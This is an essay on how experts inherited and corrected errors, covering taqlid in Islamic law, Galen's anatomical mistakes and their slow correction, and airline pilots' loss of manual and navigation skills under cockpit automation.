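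Ordinary Muslims kept some choice of their own. In an essay in *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity* (2023), Fadel discusses the maxim that a believer should consult his heart even after others have given him a legal opinion. Eriouiche explains in his *Review of Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity* that, for Fadel, the muqallid (imitator) leaves the legal reasoning to specialists he trusts but remains responsible for choosing which of them to follow. That choice might steer people away from a jurist with a bad reputation, but it will rarely protect them when a respected one has misread a text.

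### Changing the law by building on it

Judges who followed old rules still had to deal with new conditions. Jackson (1996), in *Taqlīd, Legal Scaffolding and the Scope of Legal Injunctions in Post-Formative Theory*, argues that jurists did this through "legal scaffolding", using earlier jurists' writings as a base for new interpretations.

Daniel (2017) explains in *Review of Sherman A. Jackson, Taqlīd, Legal Scaffolding* that a jurist in the founding period openly presented his view as the product of his own ijtihad. Once the four schools had recognised one another, by the later eleventh century, a jurist who wanted others to accept a new view did better to build it on an earlier jurist's work. Daniel compares this to precedent in Western courts, which saves lawyers from arguing every point from the beginning.

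Jackson thinks that taqlid also made jurists more interested in scope, meaning which people, things and situations a rule covers. This makes sense because a jurist who cannot replace a rule can still argue about what it covers.

His main example is al-Qarafi (died 1285), an Egyptian Maliki. Legal theorists distinguished general terms, which cover every member of a class, from unqualified terms, which don't specify a member or condition. "Free your slaves" is general, while "free a slave" is unqualified, since freeing any slave would satisfy it. Al-Qarafi devised a new way of interpreting such terms. Because he started from existing authorities, other jurists could accept the result as a development of what they already believed. It gave them another way to adjust the law without going back to scripture on their own.

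A jurist's ruling can depend on how he reads a rule's scope. Suppose a legal school makes craftsmen pay for any customers' goods they fail to return. A jurist who applies this rule to every craftsman in every circumstance must make a tailor pay even after a fire has destroyed the whole street. If he decides that the rule covers every craftsman but doesn't specify the circumstances, he can excuse the tailor and still say he is following the rule.

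Al-Qarafi was blunter about rulings that rest on custom. *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas* quotes his advice to muftis: "Do not cling to what is written in books for your entire life." If a questioner comes from another region, the mufti should ask about the customs there and answer accordingly. Under a handbook's ruling, for instance, the sale of a house might include the ladder because buyers and sellers in the author's city took that for granted. In a city where sellers take their ladders with them, a mufti who follows al-Qarafi will give the opposite answer while applying the same principle, that a sale includes whatever the parties would normally assume it does.

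### Were they only pretending to follow?

Al-Qarafi did all this while following earlier jurists, which raises the question of how seriously later jurists meant it when they called themselves muqallids. Jackson wrote that taqlid was "primarily about authority, not content". Al-Marakeby, in *Is Independent Legal Reasoning Incompatible with Following Earlier Jurists?* (2024), takes him to mean that muqallids were not genuine followers and credited their own views to the founders to make them more credible. Al-Marakeby objects that this dismisses what the jurists said about themselves. He blames a narrow definition of ijtihad, which leaves out the judgment needed to apply a ruling to a case.

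Al-Marakeby relies on Shatibi (died 1388), a Maliki from Muslim Spain. Shatibi wrote that rulings are abstract and general, while people act in particular circumstances, so a jurist must decide whether an act falls under the ruling. Even if a case looks identical to an old one, he has to confirm that it is. Shatibi concluded that the ijtihad of deriving rulings might die out, but the ijtihad of applying them would last until the Day of Judgement, because without it the law would exist only in people's minds. On al-Marakeby's reading, a muqallid could practise this second kind as well as a mujtahid.

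Haskafi (died 1677), an Ottoman Hanafi, denied the jurists of his day every rank of ijtihad. His commentator Ibn ʿAbidin (died 1836) understood him to put them in the lowest of Kamālpashazāde's seven ranks, which is for people who cannot tell good opinions from bad. Yet Haskafi also told them to consider changes in custom, people's circumstances, what was most beneficial and what seemed most compelling, and he was certain that some people would always be able to do this. Al-Marakeby sees no contradiction, since even a complete muqallid may use his judgment when he applies a rule.

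This explains rulings on custom well but al-Qarafi's theory of scope less well, because he proposed a general method for interpreting rules, not just a way to apply one rule to one case. A jurist who can judge what seems most compelling can also evidently tell good opinions from bad. Haskafi may have been sincere about his rank but wrong about it.

If Jackson is right, jurists corrected more of the inherited law than they admitted, and historians could find the corrections by comparing old and new rulings. If al-Marakeby is right, jurists mostly left the doctrine alone, and the law stayed flexible because of how they applied it.

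### Which errors they could correct

A misapplied rule was the easiest error to catch, because a critic could compare the judgment with the handbook. Jurists also had ways to deal with conflicting rules. When a school's early authorities had left several opinions and nobody had declared one the most authentic, Ibn Qutlubugha (died 1474), an Egyptian Hanafi, advised jurists to consider people's customs and changed circumstances, as the early authorities had done. He gave this advice while accepting that "mujtahids are gone". Jurists could also update outdated rules, though they did not always do so. Ibn ʿAbidin complained that muftis and judges who stuck to the surface meaning of old texts, without knowing how people lived, had harmed many people and deprived them of their rights.

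An error in the founding doctrine was much harder to correct. A school's founder might have based a rule on a hadith that later scholars found to be forged. A jurist who asked whether the case before him fit the rule would find that it did, and he could not appeal to a change in custom because the rule did not depend on custom. He could narrow the rule to limit the harm, but it would stay in the handbook and students would go on learning it. If he presented his change as loyal interpretation, he would also leave no record that anything had been wrong.

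Muqallids did get some of the practice they would have needed to find such errors. Hallaq describes a range of taqlid that runs from mechanical application to restating an old opinion with every argument for it, and he points out that defending an established doctrine takes as much reasoning as defending a new one. But arguing for a conclusion that one may not abandon is practice in supporting it, which is different from looking for its flaws. According to Eriouiche, Fadel finds that a school's actual rules often developed independently of its legal theory. If so, checking a rule against the theory would show little about where the rule came from or whether it was sound.

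Eriouiche compares taqlid to the paradigms of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework and occasionally replace it. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but scientists give up a framework partly because experiments keep contradicting it, and a misreading of scripture doesn't produce failed experiments. It may cause hardship, and jurists did respond to hardship, as with cash endowments, but a mistake that hurt only people without influence could last much longer.

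### Verification in the seventeenth century

Historians extended the charge of imitation from law to the other subjects that Muslim scholars studied. For much of the twentieth century, they held that Arabic-Islamic civilisation had sunk in the thirteenth or fourteenth century into an age of "imitation and compilation", which lasted until the nineteenth-century revival called the *nahda*. In *Opening the gate of verification*, El-Rouayheb (2007) rejects this picture, using evidence from logic, theology and mysticism. Scholars in these fields used "taqlid" to mean accepting a claim without knowing the evidence behind it, and contrasted it with *tahqiq*, or verification.

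Refugees and migrants carried this ideal into the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. In the first decade of the seventeenth century the Safavids, the rulers of Persia, took Azerbaijan and Shirwan from the Ottomans. Kurdish and Azeri Sunni scholars from the region went west with handbooks on logic, disputation, grammar, rhetoric and theology by Persian authors such as Dawani (died 1501). One of the Kurds settled in Damascus and taught students to read "the books of the Persians". The Damascene scholar al-Muhibbi (died 1699) wrote that this man had opened "the gate of tahqiq" in the city. Al-Muhibbi was repeating what his teachers had told him, so his account is better evidence of how scholars in Damascus remembered the change than of how ignorant they had been before it.

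Al-Muhibbi noticed that the Kurdish and Persian scholars had their own way of holding a discussion. It followed the rules of disputation (*adab al-bahth*), an art that goes back to Aristotle. One person defends a claim, and a questioner can ask him to prove a premise, show that his argument would also prove something false, or argue for the opposite conclusion. A Moroccan pilgrim described a Kurdish teacher who lectured in this spirit. The teacher offered interpretations with a "perhaps" or an "it seems", and asked his students whether they could understand the point another way. If anyone questioned the slightest detail, he stopped until they had settled it. Students in such a class could challenge a text or a teacher without seeming disloyal, because questioning was part of the lesson.

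Ottoman scholars also made reading a subject of study. Muhtaroğlu's *Review of Islamic Intellectual History in the Seventeenth Century* discusses El-Rouayheb's 2015 book, which describes a new discipline called *adab al-mutalaʿa*, or deep reading. Müneccimbaşı (died 1702) did most to create it. He taught students how to become able to analyse a book critically without a guide. This was a notable aim in a system that relied on personal teaching, where a student received an *ijaza*, a licence to teach, from his own teacher, and scholars traced their licences back from teacher to teacher. Gelenbevi, an Ottoman logician who died in 1791, could trace his to Dawani through the scholars who had come from the east. Someone who has learned to analyse a book alone can find mistakes that every teacher in such a chain has passed on.

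Another group of scholars came from the west, leaving Morocco for Egypt and Arabia when the Saʿdian dynasty collapsed, many by way of the pilgrimage to Mecca. They brought the works of the North African theologian Muhammad ibn Yusuf al-Sanusi (died 1490), along with commentaries by later North Africans such as al-Yusi (died 1691). Several settled in Cairo, where their teaching shaped al-Azhar, the city's great centre of religious learning, until the nineteenth century.

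Zabidi (died 1791), a scholar in Cairo, complained that the North Africans had made logic popular in Egypt, where people had previously studied it only now and then "to sharpen their wits". He is the best witness to the logicians' success, and a fairly reliable one, since he had no wish to flatter them. He also complained that they "had few hadith to relate". If that is true, they were getting better at testing arguments while neglecting the evidence a jurist would need to test a founder's ruling.

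### Sanusi on faith by imitation

Sanusi held that taqlid was insufficient for faith, and that a believer had to verify the truths of religion and accept them along with the reasons for them. He belonged to the Ashʿari school of theology, which sought a middle way between philosophers who in its view trusted reason too much and traditionalists who refused to use it. He set out Ashʿari doctrine in syllogisms and in terms of what is necessary, possible or impossible.

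An argument for a creator, built from premises that Muhtaroğlu attributes to Sunni theologians, gives an idea of what such reasons look like:

1. The world undergoes changes, each of which begins at some time.
2. The series of past changes cannot be infinite, because an infinite series could never have reached the present.
3. So the world had a beginning.
4. Everything that has a beginning has a cause.
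5. So the world has a cause.

Someone who has memorised the conclusion without working through these steps will not see how much depends on the second, or know what to say if a critic attacks it.

But Sanusi surely did not expect a student who checked the proofs to conclude that the world had no creator. The student could find a flaw in a proof and look for a better one, but he was not free to give up the doctrine, so his verification fell short of independent judgment. This kind of verification would train people to find mistakes in arguments while leaving the most important beliefs largely closed to revision.

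It also did not require anyone to give up taqlid in law. A scholar could insist that every believer should know the reasons for belief in God and still follow his school's rule on lame mules. So the careful theological arguments of scholars at al-Azhar don't show that they checked their legal rulings in the same way. El-Rouayheb presents verification as an alternative both to unthinking imitation and to the kind of ijtihad that returns directly to scripture.

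Scholars did sometimes reopen established judgments on large questions. Most Arabic-speaking religious scholars had been wary of the Andalusian mystic Ibn ʿArabi (died 1240), or openly hostile to him, because of the doctrine of the "unity of existence", which El-Rouayheb calls pantheist. In the seventeenth century, mystical orders from India, Persia and Anatolia spread through the Arab provinces and won support for it. Ibrahim al-Kurani (died 1690) in Medina and ʿAbd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi (died 1731) in Damascus wrote influential defences of the doctrine and answered objections the theologian Taftazani had made three centuries earlier. North African theologians condemned al-Kurani's ideas. Whether al-Kurani and al-Nabulusi corrected an error or introduced one depends on the reader's theology, and neither side had a test the other would accept.

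### The decline that reformers described

The idea of an age of imitation came largely from people who wanted to replace the tradition they were describing. El-Rouayheb traces it to nineteenth-century colonialists and to twentieth-century Arab nationalists and Islamic reformers. Many reformers used "ijtihad" to mean a licence to disregard legal precedent and return to scripture, and they dismissed their opponents as unthinking imitators. Muhammad ʿAbduh (died 1905), for example, described the Islamic world before the nineteenth century as wholly given over to imitation. Muhtaroğlu reports El-Rouayheb's view that ʿAbduh was completely unaware of the previous generation of scholars at al-Azhar, including Bajuri, who died in 1860. If so, a community can forget within about a generation what its experts could do, and later claims that those experts had lost a skill deserve some suspicion.

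Other writers compared Ottoman scholars with Galileo, Descartes and Newton and concluded that the Ottomans had done almost nothing. El-Rouayheb replies that a few Ottomans did translate European works, and he rightly objects to a double standard, since nobody calls European scholars closed-minded for ignoring Ottoman ones. Still, disputation and deep reading test arguments and texts, and neither alone would expose a false statement about nature.

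El-Rouayheb accepts the criticism that he covers only three currents of thought, but rightly says they are enough to show that the period was not stagnant. None of the three was in law, though. His evidence that scholars argued and innovated also doesn't show how often they found mistakes in what their own schools had long taught.

Mayeur-Jaouen (2024) surveys the wider debate in *In Pursuit of Reform*. She too treats the usual story, in which modernity began with Napoleon's expedition to Egypt or with the *nahda*, as a later construction. She finds a "thirst for renewal" in hadith study, mysticism and law between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. But historians who reject the story of decline disagree about what should replace it. Some have looked for an Islamic Enlightenment in the eighteenth century. Others proposed that a reformed "neo-Sufism" arose then. Later research called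 that idea into question, but Mayeur-Jaouen thinks the debates improved historians' knowledge of the period.

More recent work stresses politics. The Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal empires dominated the Muslim world in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and historians of "confessionalization" study how states like these promoted one version of the faith and made it part of their subjects' identity. A doctrine could survive because a ruler had a stake in it, even if scholars were able to see what was wrong with it.

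## Galen's anatomy: dissections that confirmed the book

For more than a thousand years, physicians from Baghdad to Bologna learned Galen's false claims that the human lower jaw consists of two bones and that a net of fine arteries lies under the human brain. An anatomist can check such claims by opening a body, whereas jurists who repeated an old misreading of scripture had no experiment to prove them wrong.

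Galen (129 to about 216) was a Greek physician from Pergamon, in what is now Turkey. He treated gladiators, and his writings later became the main medical authority in both the Islamic world and medieval Europe. According to an exhibition by the Becker Medical Library, he probably never dissected a human body and worked mostly on animals, especially monkeys. He was open about this. In *Vesalius 500 years on*, the historian Nutton (2014) paraphrases Galen's advice to his readers to dissect humans where possible, and to have a look if they found a body in a tomb. The historian Andrea Carlino, in *Representing the Body*, cites his advice that anyone who wants to see the works of nature should trust his own eyes rather than books on anatomy.

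Pelavski, Marroquin-Arroyave and colleagues (2024), in *Dissection revisited*, tested Galen's reliability by turning several chapters of his dissection manual, *Anatomical Procedures*, into 95 steps, which a veterinary surgeon followed on a dead pig for more than six hours. The team completed 66 of the steps, managed 20 in part and failed at 9. Some of the failures may only mean that Galen was more skilled at dissection. But he also described neat layers of lengthwise and circular fibres in the walls of the stomach and intestines, and the team could not see them as clearly as he claimed. The layers fit his theory of how the gut moves food, so the team suspects that the theory influenced what he saw, though they allow that another species might match his description better. Anyone who repeated Galen's animal dissections would mostly have found him right, and would have had little reason to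 doubt what he said about humans.

### One man read, another pointed and a third cut

Mondino de' Liuzzi, who taught at Bologna, finished a dissection handbook in 1316 that medical students were still using two centuries later. He reported dissecting the bodies of two women, in January and March 1315, and finding that one had a womb twice as large as the other's. So university anatomists were looking at human organs from the start, and sometimes wrote down what they saw.

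Nutton says that some Italian medical schools held about one dissection a year and that schools elsewhere very rarely held any. Carlino uses a woodcut printed in Venice in the 1490s to explain how three men shared the work. The lector sat in a raised chair and recited or read a text in Galen's tradition. The demonstrator pointed with a stick to where the cut should go, and often translated the Latin. The sector, usually a barber, did the cutting. Padua's statutes of 1465 made Mondino's book the standard text and were still in force in the seventeenth century.

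The best-known critic of this arrangement was Andreas Vesalius (1514–1564), an anatomist from Brussels who taught at Padua and published *De humani corporis fabrica* (On the Fabric of the Human Body) in 1543. He compared the lecturers to jackdaws, repeating from memory things they had never handled. He complained that the barbers were too ignorant of languages to explain what they had cut, and that they mangled the parts they were supposed to show. Vesalius was advertising himself, and an introduction from the Paris medical library BIU Santé notes that earlier anatomists had supplied models for such complaints. But the arrangement could easily hide a mistake. Mondino gave detailed instructions for exposing the net of arteries under the brain. If a barber followed them and found nothing, he had no text of his own to compare with the body, and the lecturer could assume that the barber had cut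 the net away.

### Why two centuries of dissection changed so little

Carlino's *Books of the Body* argues that so many dissections did not free anatomy from Galen because nobody was doing them to find out whether he was right. A public dissection was a lesson, and the body helped students see and remember what the text described. In addition, one man knew the text and another handled the organs. This changed in the sixteenth century, when professors began to do the cutting themselves, students dissected in private sessions and more bodies became available. For Carlino, Vesalius completed the change by asserting that observation takes priority over authority.

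Public dissections nevertheless kept their old form for decades after 1543. Puzzled by this, Carlino went through the archives of the university in Rome and concluded that the ceremony protected the anatomists. They held dissections during Carnival, under a chain of authorities that led up to the Pope. The bodies were those of condemned criminals, usually foreigners, and received a Christian burial. An anatomist who changed the ceremony might have faced a charge of desecration.

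A reviewer of the English translation wondered how Carlino would answer historians who explain the same dissections by religion, or by the functions they served. Another difficulty is that Carlino relies partly on pictures, which printers reused. Berengario da Carpi, who taught surgery at Bologna, did his own dissecting, but the 1535 Venice edition of his handbook has the traditional scene on its title page. *Berengario da Carpi and the Renaissance of Brain Anatomy* (Parent, 2019) points out that the same image also appeared in printed works by Galen and Avicenna.

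Anatomists had also been praising observation for some time without much effect. Jacques Dubois, known as Sylvius, taught Vesalius in Paris and later published a furious pamphlet against him for insulting the ancients. Yet Sylvius wrote that the eyes are more reliable than the ears and that touch is the most reliable sense. He accepted the principle that Carlino credits with ending Galen's authority, but still defended Galen.

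Nutton has a more practical explanation. Medieval readers of Latin either had no translation of Galen's anatomical works or had versions with the instructions for dissection removed. Galen's advice to trust one's own eyes comes from *On the Usefulness of the Parts*, which Niccolò da Reggio translated into Latin soon after Mondino wrote, according to *The Epic of the Thalamus in Anatomical Language*. *Anatomical Procedures* did not appear in Latin until 1529, and that translation included only the first eight of its fifteen books and the beginning of the ninth. Latin readers therefore had Galen's advice about two centuries before they had his instructions for dissection.

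Readers of Arabic, by contrast, had a translation of the manual from about the ninth century but few bodies to dissect. The National Library of Medicine's *Islamic Culture and the Medical Arts* concludes that nobody practised systematic human dissection in the medieval Islamic world or in Christian lands at the time.

### Doubts about Galen in Arabic

Physicians who wrote in Arabic criticised Galen long before the Italians did. Al-Razi (died about 932), from Rayy in Persia, wrote a book called *Doubts about Galen*, whose preface praises Galen. The James Lind Library's *Shukuk ala Jalinus* gives translated passages in which al-Razi tests accepted methods on his own patients. When he used one method to predict the course of an illness, about 300 of some 2,000 patients followed the opposite course. He kept the method, since it had been right about 85% of the time, but he stopped announcing predictions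 unless the signs were clear. He also kept looking for a treatment for acute diseases that would avoid harmful mistakes.

Al-Razi had an advantage over anatomists because he saw his patients recover or get worse whether or not he set out to test anything. But a physician could treat patients for forty years without learning how many bones the lower jaw has.

ʿAbd al-Latif al-Baghdadi (1162–1231), a physician and philosopher, was in Egypt when famine and epidemic struck in 1201–2, leaving enough skeletons for him to compare with Galen's descriptions. In Abdel-Halim's translation, in *Human Anatomy*, he says that all the authorities agreed with Galen that the lower jaw is two bones joined firmly at the chin. He examined more than 2,000 skulls and always found a single bone with no joint. He then had other people examine jaws, first in his presence and then in his absence, and they found the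 same.

Abdel-Halim rightly admires the large sample and the repeat examinations, but he also claims that physicians in the medieval Islamic world regularly dissected humans, which the National Library of Medicine doubts. ʿAbd al-Latif's own story counts against the claim. If his colleagues had regularly dissected human heads, he would probably not have needed famine victims' remains to discover that the jaw is one bone.

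He presented the result respectfully. Galen took the greatest care to verify what he reported, he wrote, but "direct observation is a more true source of knowledge than his reports". He added that one could try to explain what Galen had said. In a different book, he attacked his contemporaries for relying on a few textbooks, such as Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, and wanted them to return to Hippocrates and Galen. People were still testing what Galen had said after about 1,200 years, he wrote, and still found that it agreed with what they observed. Joosse and Pormann (2010), in *Decline and Decadence in Iraq and Syria after the Age of Avicenna?*, use that book as evidence against the idea that Islamic medicine declined after the twelfth century.

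He was talking there about the nature of drugs and foods, such as whether opium is "cold" and pepper "hot", and claims of that sort pass a test much more easily than a claim about the number of bones. But he evidently saw no conflict between correcting Galen and trusting him. He noticed the error about the jaw despite his admiration for Galen, and it did not make him suspect the rest of Galen's anatomy.

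The Syrian physician and jurist Ibn al-Nafis (died 1288) also corrected Galen, who had taught that blood passes from the right side of the heart to the left through invisible pores in the wall between them. Ibn al-Nafis wrote that the wall is solid and that the blood must go through the lungs. It is uncertain whether he had dissected a heart or worked this out by argument. European writers first described the same route about three centuries later.

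### The network under the brain

According to Parent, Galen thought that blood carried a "vital spirit" to the base of the brain, where the net of arteries that anatomists called the *rete mirabile* ("wonderful network") refined it into an "animal spirit". He believed the brain stored this spirit in its cavities and sent it out through hollow nerves to produce sensation and movement. Sheep and oxen have such a network, but humans do not. Leonardo da Vinci still drew one on a human brain at about the time he was dissecting human bodies.

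Berengario went looking for it. In his 1521 commentary on Mondino he reports opening over a hundred heads with hardly any other purpose, and admits that the network still puzzled him. He had often seen and touched something like a net near the pituitary gland, and could not decide whether this was what Galen meant. So he devised a better test:

1. Galen said that the arteries divide into very fine branches just above the base of the skull, and that these branches form the network.
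2. If so, a thin probe pushed down one of the large arteries from above would get stuck in the network.
3. Berengario pushed a probe down these arteries many times, and it went straight to the base of the skull.
4. So the arteries do not divide there in the way Galen described.

Berengario concluded that Galen had imagined the network without ever seeing it, and that everyone since had relied on Galen's word. In his shorter handbook he denied outright that the network exists. But he kept the theory of animal spirit, which had depended on the network, by moving the spirit's production to the small arteries of the membrane around the brain. He argued that nature does not use many parts where a few will do.

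Other anatomists did not follow him. About sixteen years later, the German anatomist Johann Dryander printed a drawing of the human brain with the network clearly marked. Vesalius, by then a professor at Padua who dissected with his own hands, included the network in a set of plates in 1538 and labelled it as the place where vital spirit becomes animal spirit.

In the *Fabrica*, five years later, Vesalius denied that humans have the network. He admitted that he had used the heads of sheep or oxen to show it in his public lectures. He harshly criticized earlier anatomists who had described it on Galen's authority, but did not mention that Berengario had already rejected it.

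This confession suggests that the division of labour does not fully explain why the error lasted. Vesalius knew the text, did the dissecting himself and had human heads to examine, yet he still taught that humans have the network. When a human head did not show it, he treated this as a problem with the demonstration and used an animal's head that did.

### Did Vesalius break with Galen?

In the traditional account, anatomists believed everything in Galen until Vesalius looked for himself. His contemporaries already considered his work momentous. In 1566 the court physician Thaddeus Hagecius compared him with Copernicus, whose book on the motion of the earth came out in 1543, the same year as Vesalius's *Fabrica*, according to Nutton's *Andreas Vesalius and his Fabrica, 1537–1564*.

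Many historians now find more continuity. Cunningham (1997) argues that the great Renaissance anatomists were emulating the ancients by reviving their research projects. On this view, Vesalius was following Galen's instructions, which he knew well from revising a Latin translation of *Anatomical Procedures* for publication in the early 1540s. In his review, *Andrew Cunningham, The anatomical Renaissance*, Nutton agrees and calls Vesalius the first to carry out Galen's programme of human dissection, but he rejects Cunningham's claim that religion determined how each anatomist worked. Cunningham makes Vesalius a Lutheran, partly because he published in Basel, although Vesalius came from a strongly Catholic region and served the Catholic emperor Charles V.

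Nutton's *Renaissance Anatomy* adds reasons to be cautious about Vesalius's own account. Most anatomists already agreed that human bodies were the best guide to human anatomy, and used animals because they could seldom get human corpses. The later parts of the *Fabrica* also depend heavily on animals, and often repeat Galen word for word. Most of Galen's followers thought Vesalius was developing Galen's ideas. Some who attacked him may have been as angry about his careless scholarship as about his rudeness.

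The revision is convincing about method, but Vesalius used Galen's method to reject a great many of Galen's statements, and he did it in public. In 1540 students at Bologna invited him to dissect alongside the lectures of Matteo Corti, a conservative Galenist. Over about fifteen days, with three human bodies and six dogs, he repeatedly challenged what Galen had written, according to the Becker Medical Library's *Vesalius in Italy, and Writing the Fabrica*. A person can be loyal to a teacher like Galen by keeping his conclusions or by redoing his work, and the results may be very different. Al-Shafiʿi's followers had faced a similar choice, since their founder had forbidden anyone to follow him.

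Vesalius did not redo all of Galen's anatomy. He never took a firm position on the pores in the wall of the heart, according to *From the anatomical teaching dissection to tuition at the bedside*.

### Why single corrections did not spread

The Venetian physician Niccolò Massa, who had published his own anatomy book in 1536, complained that the *Fabrica* contained nothing new. He said everyone knew that Galen had made mistakes, and that he could have written the book himself if he had not had a wife, several children and patients to look after. Nutton tells this as a joke at Massa's expense, but agrees that Vesalius made relatively few new discoveries. If Massa was even partly right, many anatomists each knew of a few of Galen's errors, but nobody had the time or the duty to collect them.

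ʿAbd al-Latif's correction was hard for anyone else to confirm because it relied on skulls that a catastrophe had made available by chance. He reported it in a book about Egypt, alongside the country's plants, animals and inhabitants. According to Garrison-Morton's *Abdallatif al-Baghdadi*, an edition with a Latin translation came out at Oxford in 1800. By then Vesalius had long since found for himself that the lower jaw is a single bone.

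People also studied anatomy for religious reasons, which did not require them to find mistakes. Many Muslim scholars valued it chiefly because it displayed God's wisdom, and the philosopher Averroes said that studying dissection increases a person's faith. Christian anatomists shared this purpose. An anatomist could admire the design of the hand even if the book was wrong about some of its tendons.

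Not everyone thought that the senses should settle a dispute. Pietro Pomponazzi, a professor of philosophy, was lecturing on Aristotle's account of animals in Bologna around the time Berengario published his commentary. According to Nutton, Pomponazzi once dissected a hen to check a statement by the medieval philosopher Albertus Magnus and found nothing. He accepted that direct experience should override Aristotle on things Aristotle had not seen. But on other points, he said, the doctors' evidence seemed closer to the senses but was not fully convincing.

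A follower of Galen could also accept new evidence and still maintain that Galen had been right. Galen had counted seven bones in the human breastbone, and Vesalius found three. *A Concise History of the Principal Discoveries in Anatomy* reports Sylvius's reply that men in Galen's day had been taller and had seven, while the present "dwarfish" century had only three. Anatomists could have tested this by opening an ancient tomb. Without such a test, the reply could excuse any mistake, because any body that contradicted Galen could be dismissed as modern. The Italian anatomists Gabriele Falloppio and Bartolomeo Eustachi thought the excuse ridiculous, but they suggested a kinder one, that the breastbone starts out in the embryo as seven pieces of cartilage.

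Unlike ʿAbd al-Latif and Berengario, Vesalius had a general explanation of why Galen went wrong. He said that Galen had described monkeys and other animals. This explanation accounted for the errors about the jaw, the breastbone and the network as examples of one mistake, and anatomists could look for more errors wherever humans differ from those animals. ʿAbd al-Latif had only suggested that someone might look for a general explanation. Berengario thought that Galen had invented the network, which was unfair, since Galen had probably seen it in an animal. His accusation also gave anatomists no way to tell which other structures Galen might have invented. Galen had never hidden his use of animals, so any careful reader could have used that fact to explain his errors centuries earlier.

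Printing then made it easier for anatomists to correct one another. The *Fabrica* had large, detailed pictures tied closely to the text, so a reader dissecting a body could compare it with both. According to the Becker Medical Library, Falloppio, who taught at Padua, adopted Vesalius's approach and soon pointed out places where Vesalius himself had relied on ancient authority. Falloppio published his observations in 1561, and Vesalius wrote a book in reply.

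## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airlines expect their pilots to show repeatedly that they can fly without help, whereas for centuries hardly anyone expected anatomists to check Galen. In a simulator, researchers can also switch off the automation and measure, in feet and knots, how well a pilot can still fly.

### What the automation does on a normal flight

Airline pilots typically fly by hand for only the first and last few minutes of a flight, according to *Pilot Handling Skills*. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the systems they rely on in between. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements the aircraft needs, and the autopilot and autothrottle can make them. Pilots enter the whole route into the flight management computer before departure, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's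 position and starts each new leg at the right point. An alerting system monitors the instruments, announces failures and often recommends a remedy.

While the automation flies the plane, the pilots' job is to check it. When the computer calculates where to start descending, they should make a rough calculation of their own, and when the plane turns onto a new course, they should check the chart. Pilots who do this keep practising navigation. An ordinary flight also arrives safely if they enter the route and then think about something else, but they don't get that practice.

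Manufacturers are now automating the take-off too. In November 2026 Brazil's aviation regulator certified a system for Embraer's E195-E2 that controls the aircraft's pitch and bank from the start of the take-off roll (Daleo, 2026, *Brazil Certifies Embraer's Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2*). Embraer says the E195-E2 is the first commercial aircraft to have such a system.

### Steady hands and lost places

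In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was. US rules on recent practice fit this finding. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility without passengers, but may not fly on instruments after six months without flying.

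Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has the same effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. A second pilot sat beside each one and carried out orders, but was told not to point out mistakes.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. During the arrival, pilots flying without the autopilot or flight director went off course once in 48 opportunities. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots 7 times and an assigned height by more than 300 feet 5 times. With all the automation on, the same pilots never went off course, missed the speed 4 times and missed the height once, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off.

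Partial automation caused more trouble when pilots had to break off an approach and climb away. Those steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle still on missed their target speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 when the flight director was also off.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one pilot avoided significant errors. Four did not set the final course printed on the chart, and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have broken off the approach. Three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away. Nearly all of them tuned the radios correctly, so they still knew how the equipment worked, but they had lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told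 Inside Science that keeping up this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

Finally, the team secretly disabled the failure alerts and gave each pilot three faults to deal with.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned height |
| One heading indicator is off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
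| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who never looked at another altimeter left their assigned altitude. In the airspeed failure, the pilots had no reliable airspeed reading, so they had to work out what was happening from other signs. Half of them set off the stall warning no more than twice, while the rest set it off 4 to 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

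The experimenters also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their mental skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing. The correlations are weak support for this, because a pilot who was inattentive during the experiment would also make more mistakes without having lost any skill. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment shows what they could not do but not how much better they had once been.

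### Pilots who land often and pilots who seldom land

Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, addressed that problem by comparing pilots with a lot of recent practice to pilots with little. A short-haul pilot may fly several legs in a day, while a long-haul pilot spends most of a trip in cruise and shares the few landings with colleagues. An airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots, who formed four groups of captains and first officers from its short-haul Airbus A320s and long-haul A340s. The short-haul groups had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days, and the long-haul groups two to four.

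*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes a task in which the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind and light rain with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots had to fly by hand, following the radio beams that mark the path to the runway. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the path than the short-haul pilots. A pilot's fleet, long-haul or short-haul, predicted accuracy better than any other factor, including total flying hours and years since flight school. The long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers.

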